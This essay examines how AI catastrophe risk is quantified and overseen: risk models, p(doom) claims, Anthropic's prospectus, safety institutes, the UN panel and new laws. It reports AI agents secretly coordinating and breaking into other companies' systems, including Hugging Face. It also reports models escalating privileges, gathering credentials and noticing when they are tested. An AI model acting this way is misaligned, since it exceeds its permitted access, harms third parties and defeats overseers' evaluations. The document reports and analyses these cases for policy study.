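Completeness was already a problem for reactor models, even though a reactor has a known purpose. It is harder to achieve for general-purpose AI, which has no fixed list of uses. Participants in the workshop concluded that many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a few of the many possible scenarios. A lower bound can help people choose which danger to tackle first, but it cannot show that a system is safe. A model like SaferAI's also has difficulty with new kinds of attack. It gives an estimate of zero for any attack that nobody carries out today, because it multiplies the attack's current rate by the increase due to AI.

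An attacker's skill can affect a company's defences much as a common-cause failure affects a reactor's safeguards, since AI that is good at breaking in will probably also be good at avoiding detection. Suppose an attacker must succeed at nine steps, and AI gives them either a 60% chance at every step or a 90% chance at every step, with both cases equally likely. Treating the steps as independent, with an average chance of 75% each, gives the attack a 7.5% chance of success. Allowing for the shared skill raises this to 20%.

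Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume their factors are independent. They explain that this is hard to avoid because five factors have ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors have 45. Murray and colleagues partly addressed this by asking for the chance of each step given success at the previous one, and by tying several steps to the same benchmark. Victims can also be linked. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that attacks can spread through connected systems. Links between victims matter most for the chance of an exceptionally bad year, which a yearly average does not show.

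The best AI systems change every few months, whereas a reactor changes slowly and its owner knows about most of the changes. The cyberattack study uses benchmark scores taken in October 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since then. The workshop's participants generally wanted modellers to revise their work when an important assumption fails or a much more capable system appears, and not only on fixed dates. They doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

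Attackers look for ways around a safety system, and an AI model might too, unlike a reactor's valves. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing advanced AI to assessing a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running. Defenders also react, but Murray and colleagues left out new defences on the grounds that attackers usually adopt AI faster. They also assumed that criminals could get past any safeguards built into the AI. Both choices raise their estimates, while the missing scenarios lower them, so it is unknown whether the estimates are too high or too low overall, as it was for Rasmussen's core melt figure.

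*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) takes a rival approach, using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. The network can include defences, but Jackson and colleagues, some of whom developed this approach, point out that the standard form cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics because defenders have changed theirs.

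### Whether to calculate anyway

The best argument for these models is that they give critics something definite to correct. A reader can find the tenfold ambiguity in the ransomware figures because the team published its working, but could not find a comparable error in a bare statement that the risk was "very low". A numerical limit also gives some warning as risk approaches it, which is why the Bayesian-network paper calls for quantitative thresholds.

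Models can also rank dangers and remedies even when their totals are wrong. Jackson and colleagues describe two models whose estimates of yearly damage differ widely, but which both rank the same measure, out of three, as the one that would reduce it most. That shared ranking would be useful, as the Rasmussen study's findings on small pipe breaks were. The cyberattack study does not yet offer rankings of that quality. AI helped most with different steps in different scenarios, and some apparent differences came from how Claude stated its ranges.

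However, a calculated figure can look much better founded than it is. An appendix to the cyberattack study gives the simulation's most likely total as $103,297,672.4354, precise to a hundredth of a cent, for a quantity that could plausibly be $9 million or $1.7 billion. The study presents its results with warnings, as Rasmussen's team did, but officials quoted the team's figures without them. Some workshop participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such poor data, because the detail could give "a false sense of accuracy". They preferred using several simple models that aim for the right order of magnitude.

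On balance the calculations are worth doing, provided that nobody uses the total to declare a system safe. But they do not remove the influence of interested parties. A company that wanted a low figure could choose the smaller number of successful attacks, treat related steps as independent and leave out awkward scenarios, and it could defend each choice. Publishing the inputs reveals these choices only to people with time to check them, and a full set of AI risk models would contain thousands of estimates.

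Few people are qualified to do that checking, and many of them know one another's work. Developers of all three methods described here helped write the workshop paper. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out SaferAI's approach, thanks two of the people who wrote the general AI procedure for advice and review. These researchers have a professional interest in seeing such methods adopted, which makes their long list of the methods' failings more credible.

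Some workshop participants thought that AI companies should have to produce at least the basic risk models for their own systems, and that outsiders should be free to challenge those models using independent information. They also thought that an organisation that helps a company build a risk model should not later audit it. Disclosure was harder to settle, because the detailed figures a critic needs might also help an attacker. The participants favoured publishing the general findings and giving the sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies, which would leave most readers unable to repeat the calculation.

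## Public statements of the chance of an AI catastrophe

On 5 October 2026, Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked representatives of four AI companies to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). She had a package of AI bills before the council and had called all 51 members to a hearing on the technology's dangers.

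Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered "I don't know". Dwyer added that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was remotely acceptable, and that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called this "flippant at best". Shane Cahill of Meta said he had no precise framework in front of him for quantifying the risk, which Menin found "troubling at best", according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff from Anthropic and Google could not give a number either. A fifth company, SpaceXAI, did not attend despite a subpoena.

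Menin's question was hard to answer because the risk "in the worst case" could mean either how likely the worst case is or how much harm it would do, and because she named no event or period. Dwyer was also right that 1% and 20% are both far above the risks other dangerous industries accept. In the dispute over failed reactor shutdowns, the regulator's staff wanted no more than one major accident per million reactor-years. But an "extremely strong case" for control has to show that the chance of losing control is very small, and nobody can judge whether the case is strong enough without some idea of how small that chance is.

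Three former employees of AI companies also testified. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, warned that the companies were poor at noticing when their safety work had failed. In his example, AI agents with reasonable scores on alignment tests secretly coordinated during an internal OpenAI test and broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI took days to find out.

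### What the percentages refer to

People in the AI industry use the term p(doom) for a person's own probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. It expresses a degree of belief rather than a frequency. The table lists some of the best-known recent statements.

| Speaker | Chance | Event | Period | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | September 2026 |
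| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | September 2026 |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Over 50% | Humanity loses control of AI, on the current path | None given | October 2026 |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | About 33% | AI takeover | None given | Reported October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | September 2025 |
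| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 20% | "Annihilation" | None given | February 2025 |

Coxon and Hubinger may agree, even though Coxon's figure looks five times as high. Coxon was talking about loss of control, which he said could end in extinction. If he thinks loss of control has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, his estimate for extinction would be a little over 10% too. His figure also assumes that the world stays on its current path. If he gave even odds that it would leave that path, and thought that leaving would remove the danger, his overall estimate for loss of control could be as low as 25%.

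Leaving out the time period makes even more difference. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 1% each year could truthfully report a p(doom) of 10% over ten years, 22% over 25 years, or 52% by 2100. Most speakers in the table named no period, so nobody can convert their figures to a common one. Christiano specified a period, though only loosely, and gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes his phrase "meaningful risk", which could describe a chance of 2% or 30%.

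Estimates also change as people repeat them. Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview that there might be a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) gives the same range, without a date, as Amodei's probability that AI "destroys humanity". This is a stronger claim than Amodei's, because a civilisation can survive a catastrophe.

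Hubinger's statement, which he posted on X in September, was also misreported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his words "within the next decade" but then describes them as a prediction for 2030, which would more than double the danger per year. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, literally gives the chance that AI will be *able* to kill everyone, but Hubinger almost certainly meant the chance that it will do so.

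Shendruk's main complaint is that p(doom) has no data behind it and that a percentage makes a guess sound scientific. She is right about the data, but the lack of it counts equally against low figures, so dismissing 10% as a guess does not show that the chance is 0.1%.

Hubinger's figure is also compatible, at least in principle, with Anthropic's formal risk reports. In those reports, the company had rated the danger from its own current models "low" a few weeks earlier, whereas Hubinger was speaking of every developer's AI over ten years. Someone who saw only his figure would form a very different impression of what people at Anthropic believe than someone who saw only the reports.

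### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

A survey can avoid some of these problems by asking many people the same question. In the largest survey on this subject, conducted in late 2023, the research group AI Impacts received responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those it had invited. It randomly assigned each respondent one of several versions of a question about extinction.

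The best-known comparison between specialists and trained forecasters dates from 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts, some of them AI specialists, and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. For several months they made estimates, exchanged arguments and revised their answers.

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
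| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
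| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |

The first and third rows cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total, yet the researchers who saw the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. If a few extra words can double the median of a large survey, a reader should not make much of the difference between one person's 10% and another's 20%. The survey is better evidence that serious concern was common in the field, since between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording, gave a chance of at least 10%.

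In the tournament, the specialists' median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Each group had a weakness. People who already worry about AI are more likely to become specialists in its dangers. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved within a year or two, and they had no record on questions about the end of the century. A contest also cannot reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so the incentives that encourage honest forecasts about elections do not work here.

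The institute checked some of the short-term forecasts in 2025. That July, AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists at 8.6%. Both groups had expected much slower progress, the superforecasters especially, so a low estimate of danger that rests on slow progress needs revising. This doesn't establish that the specialists were right about extinction, because the institute found no clear relation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

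If the risk is spread evenly over the years, Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in a decade is over 200 times the superforecasters' annual rate and about 27 times the specialists'. Some of that difference may reflect four years of rapid progress in AI, since all the tournament's forecasts were made before ChatGPT was released. Nobody has published a repeat of the tournament that would show how much.

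*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey about policy, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Their answers can't be converted into probabilities, because somebody who puts the risk at 1% may think that far too high to accept, while somebody who puts it at 20% may oppose a pause for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

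### What the speakers may gain

The company representatives in New York had good reason to give no figure. One of the bills before the council required outside approval for AI systems used in the city. A high figure would have strengthened the case for that bill, and a low one would have contradicted colleagues such as Hubinger and looked foolish after an accident. The representatives may also not have known the probability. The experts who refused to give Brookhaven a number in 1957 had no obvious commercial motive.

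Executives can gain from warning that AI is dangerous. The warning makes their product seem powerful, which interests investors. It can also lead to rules that burden small rivals more than a large company that already employs safety staff. Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all agreed that AI development needed to slow down. A slowdown that applied to everyone would save each of them the cost of racing the others. But an executive who frightens the public may get much stricter rules than he wanted, or a ban.

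Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, and a high figure makes his department more important. It could also have embarrassed his employer, which was about to sell shares to the public.

For those who have left, the most likely rewards are attention and a clear conscience. Coxon was little known until he resigned, and within a month he was addressing the council as a leading advocate of regulation. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, whose work matters more if the danger is great. One of the bills would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines on companies that break the law. Stating a p(doom) would not qualify, because whistleblowers would need evidence of an offence.

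The politicians also had an interest, since alarming testimony made Menin's bills look more urgent. Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked the companies which one guardrail they would resist hardest, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). This question was more revealing than asking for a percentage, because a company knows what it would resist even if it doesn't know the chance of extinction.

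### Whether talk of danger is marketing

Some critics think the warnings are mainly advertising. The State of AI, a news site, describes existential risk as product differentiation for Anthropic, since it is easy to talk about and helps mark the company out as the careful one. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety. Lennard (2026) argues instead, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

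These arguments explain why a company might talk about danger, but they are not evidence about whether the danger exists, since a company could profit from a true warning. Lennard's charge could be correct even if every executive were sincere, because it concerns what the public hears about rather than what executives believe.

The marketing argument also fits some speakers much better than others. It hardly fits Coxon. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that he gave up stock options in a company expected to go public soon. How much he gave up is uncertain, because he had been at Anthropic for only some months and employees usually earn their options over several years. Kokotajlo is a clearer case, because when he left OpenAI in 2024 he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, expecting this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later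 dropped the demand and let him keep the shares, but he didn't know that would happen when he refused.

Resigning at a personal sacrifice is evidence of sincerity about the reason for resigning, though a sincere person can be wrong. Turner left Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract that, he told the council, had no restrictions against "killer robots or mass spying". His departure shows how strongly he felt about that contract, but it gives little reason to trust his estimate of a one in three chance of catastrophe.

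The 2023 survey is also evidence against the marketing argument. Many of the respondents were university researchers with no AI model to sell, and they still gave a median of 5% or more. They had some interest in making their field seem important, but anonymous survey answers do little to promote it.

The companies' statements in New York can be read as evidence for or against the argument that a high p(doom) is marketing. No company announced a high p(doom) at the hearing, even though it had a large audience, which suggests that such estimates don't sell products. But that audience was writing regulations, and it would roughly fit the marketing argument if a company spoke of extinction to investors and of safety to legislators.

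Critics can also point to what companies do. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, notes that Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. That is hard to reconcile with a one in four chance that things go really, really badly. Anthropic's defenders can answer that if it stopped alone, its rivals would carry on and the danger would be no smaller. They may be right, but a company interested only in profit would also keep going, so Anthropic's conduct cannot show whether it believes its own warnings.

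### What Anthropic told investors

A company selling shares to the American public must file a prospectus describing the risks, and investors can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits important facts. Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, three weeks after the hearing. In it, the company warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan reports that the company acknowledged that this concern existed even "within our organization".

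Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares their 69,800 words with the 15,600 in Meta's prospectus and calls Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in history. Their length is a poor guide to how dangerous Anthropic thinks AI is, because they also cover computing bills, the loss of large customers and a dispute with the Pentagon.

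The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the prospectus too mild. He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most problems with the models' goals as ordinary ones, and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Mills was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. It is restrained by the second standard, because "could pose" is true of any probability above zero and Amodei had spoken of 25%.

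The State of AI argues that the prospectus deserves more weight than the company's earlier warnings, because managers issued it under legal liability to prospective investors. That liability is a good reason to think Anthropic was unwilling to deny the risk, but it mainly discourages omissions. An investor who loses money can sue over a danger the company left out but has much less to complain of if the company exaggerated one, so lawyers include whatever might later matter. Amodei's and Hubinger's figures were already in the newspapers, and leaving extinction out would have been hard to defend. The prospectus is therefore not independent confirmation of what they had said.

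Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats the wording as a precedent for other AI companies. If their lawyers copy it, investors will learn less from the phrase each time it appears.

The prospectus is more informative about specific incidents. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

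Anthropic also admitted that models may notice when it is testing them, which it called a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. It added that it might become less able to measure whether the models' goals match its intentions. METR had raised similar doubts about the tests behind Anthropic's "very low" grade in March. The company had now disclosed such doubts to investors itself, but without connecting them to the grade.

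Anthropic also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Similarly, insurers in 1957 would cover only a small part of the damage a nuclear reactor might cause. The warning concerns the size of the loss, not its probability, but it implies that insurers are unlikely to offer full cover for such a catastrophe, so the public will not have a premium to compare with the stated probabilities.

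## Government bodies, expert panels and legal duties to assess AI risk

Since 2023, governments and international organisations have set up several bodies to assess advanced AI. The main ones publish test results or qualitative judgements but no probability of catastrophe, so they do not give outsiders an independent estimate to compare with a company's claims. Outsiders have no insurance premium to use for this either. Several laws now require companies to assess the danger, but all of them leave the estimate to the company.

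### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests the most powerful models before their release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, but only with the companies' consent. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or delay a release.

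The institute mostly publishes test results, such as how often a model completes a hacking exercise. Anyone with the same tests and model could check these frequencies, but they don't measure how often a real attacker would succeed, let alone how likely a catastrophe is. The institute states its broader conclusions in words. On 30 November 2026, it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. The same day, The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

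The government that runs the institute also promotes the AI industry. When it renamed the institute, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using Claude in public services. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute in the same package as £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would also give a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but accepting the credits gives the government a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models the institute tests.

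The Atomic Energy Commission had the same two duties, and it could also license reactors. The British institute doesn't issue licenses, so a lenient finding from it would be worth less to a company. Its view in November was awkward for a government trying to attract AI investment, which suggests that the promotional duty had not stopped it from expressing unwelcome views. Outsiders can't tell whether the institute chose not to publish other findings.

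In the United States, the government body that tests AI models is also responsible for promoting the industry. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told CAISI to act as the industry's main contact in government for testing, and to oppose foreign regulation that it considered burdensome to American companies. Congress had allowed the AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024, far less than the British institute's budget. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to American models.

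In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation reporting that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The evaluation gave test scores, which others could try to reproduce because DeepSeek's models are free to download. Being able to check the scores matters because CAISI had orders to support American AI and reached the conclusion its department would have liked best.

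The Department of Commerce can stop a model without any published estimate of its risk. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) recount in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that in June 2026 the department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days. The government imposed and lifted it at its own discretion, and no statutory process required it to show how dangerous it thought the models were.

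### Two international panels with one chairman

The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a regular review of the scientific evidence. Bengio (2026) led more than 100 experts in producing *International AI Safety Report 2026* for this review, and the experts had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

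The report reviews other people's research and does no testing of its own. Its first full edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought a loss of control over AI was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This accurately describes a divided field, but it is less informative than the 1957 Brookhaven poll, which at least showed in numbers how far apart the experts were.

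In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel says that its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants and took office in February 2026. They publish an annual report and shorter briefs, and may not prescribe policy. The UN cannot review or change their findings.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, also co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Agreement between the two bodies would therefore not amount to two fully independent opinions. The reviews of the NRC's 1990 reactor study had the same weakness, because one man chaired one review and sat on the other.

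The first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concerned a break-in in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said in the release that the three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

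The brief gives no probability. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. Both choices are sound, because one contained incident shows that a failure is possible but is little evidence of how often a much worse one would happen. The press release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is more alarming than the panel's own statement of what it can predict. In 1975, by contrast, the NRC's press release was more reassuring than the study behind it.

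Producing assessments quickly also leaves less time for review. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six or seven years over each assessment, which allows extensive review of drafts. The AI panel can't take that long, because its assessments would describe models that nobody used any more. Its annual reports therefore get less scrutiny, and its briefs get even less.

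### The dispute over the UN panel's funders

Four days after the release, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies it had assessed. The story comes from a single outlet, the British news site Byline Times. According to its headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

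That acknowledgement means less than it may seem to, because the panel's founding rules were written on the assumption that members will have conflicts. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires every candidate to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so once appointed. But it does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and it sets no rule for when a member must stay out of a decision. A member could therefore declare a serious conflict, obey the rules and still help to write the relevant finding.

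One similar tie was already public. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer AI. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has also funded a good deal of research on the dangers of AI. This shows why "ties to funders" is hard to interpret, since the same donor may gain as an investor if people trust AI companies and, as a philanthropist, may want people to worry about them. It is not evidence that money affected any finding. The September brief harshly criticised OpenAI, so it is hard to see as a favour to that company's investors, though it would have suited donors who wanted governments to take the danger more seriously.

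Tucker and colleagues described the gap in the rules in July, before the Byline Times story. The panel's preliminary report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not include amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues wrote that these omissions were not evidence of capture. They wanted a standing committee on conflicts, rules for recusal, and public declarations from each member. They also compared the panel with older scientific bodies, and the table adds the European Union's panel on AI to that comparison.

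| Body | What it does about members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's declaration in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | A standing committee reviews confidential declarations |
| UN panel on AI | Members must declare interests, with no duty in the resolution to publish them |
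| EU scientific panel on AI | Experts should be independent of every AI provider |

The AI panel also has to write its own detailed procedures, whereas a plenary of member governments decides the IPCC's. Oweke attributes the difference to governments that could not agree and settled for a vague resolution. By his count, four of the AI panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The resolution allows at most two members from any one employer but does not exclude AI companies.

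The critics also have connections. Oweke used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries that wanted governments to have more say over the panel. Virginia Dignum, who co-wrote the July article, served on the body that first recommended creating the panel. The website that published the article has received Omidyar money. These connections are known because the critics or their publishers disclosed them, as the critics were asking the panel's members to do.

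Some governments worry more about each other than about companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia. Inquirer quotes an American delegate's complaint about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently. The same three bodies supply the panel's secretariat, so "independently" overstates their separation from the panel, although the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

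The European Union's rules are stricter. Experts on its scientific panel should be independent of any provider of AI systems (European Union, 2025), which would exclude employees of the big AI developers. The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, and the panel can alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

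Even this rule does not explicitly cover researchers whose work depends on a donor with shares in an AI company. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued that the Commission could not "actively manage" conflicts because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics. If that is right, only a complete ban on such funding would work, and it would exclude many of the people who understand the models. The Lewis Committee dealt with a similar shortage of experts by including people with opposing leanings and disclosing those leanings publicly.

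### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Of the main texts in force or agreed by late 2026, the Code comes closest to requiring a number. Companies that sign it promise to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. But they may express the estimate as a percentage range or a word such as "moderate", so a grade like Anthropic's "low" could satisfy the Code.

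The Code also requires independent outside evaluators unless the company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal, because few organisations can do the work. The company sends its full report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

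California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with making weapons of mass destruction and a model evading its developer's control. This describes the event much more clearly than Anthropic's phrase "contributed significantly" to a disaster. However, the law sets no probability threshold for a material risk.

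SB 53 requires each company to write and publish its own framework, including the thresholds it will use. When a company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how far outside evaluators took part, though it does not have to use any. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risk from models it uses internally, but the public does not see these summaries.

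New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to the California law. The act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report on them each year. That office could become a better check than California has if it employs people able to challenge a company's reasoning.

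The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump met the heads of the large AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, call it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and goals, to arrange outside evaluations, and to have an independent board committee review internal progress reports. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) also describes a mix of internal and external reviews.

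| Text | Who estimates | Who checks | What becomes public | Maximum cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The company | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | A summary, where necessary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | The company | No compulsory outside evaluator | The framework and summaries of assessments | $1 million per violation |
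| New York, RAISE Act | The company | A new state office | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | The company | Outside evaluators and a board committee | No announced penalty for publishing nothing | No announced penalty |

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe the EU $1.5 billion for giving the Commission misleading information, but it could owe California at most $1 million for one false statement about catastrophic risk. The publicity from a California fine, and perhaps lawsuits by investors, would hurt the company more than the fine itself.

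Proving that a risk estimate is false is also very difficult. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a company said the chance of a catastrophe was below one in 10,000 when its internal papers showed that its own analysts thought it was one in 100, a prosecutor could bring a case. If the company had written "very low", its lawyers could answer that one in 100 is very low. The law therefore gives companies a reason to prefer vague terms, unless a regulator requires them to define those terms.

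These laws work better against false statements of fact, because records can show, for example, whether a filter was switched on or whether an outside evaluator saw the model. Penalties for misstating such facts make an estimate based on many of them harder to distort, even when nobody can test the estimate itself.

The White House accord has no fines and, so far, no way to establish the facts. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the models were so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to get into them. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote him as saying, "They're going to be policing each other". Competitors would have a motive to find each other's faults, but a company cannot police a rival whose models and records it cannot inspect. Izaguirre says the arrangement largely lets the companies police themselves.

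Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoing. Duball observes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for deceiving the public. A company that broke a published safety promise would be a natural case for the commission. Private lawsuits may fill part of the gap. The plaintiffs in one class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach rely on California's computer fraud law and argue that the autonomy of OpenAI's agents does not excuse the company.

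### The proposals of autumn 2026

Few people involved thought the accord was enough. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, but Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier congressional report obsolete. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger.

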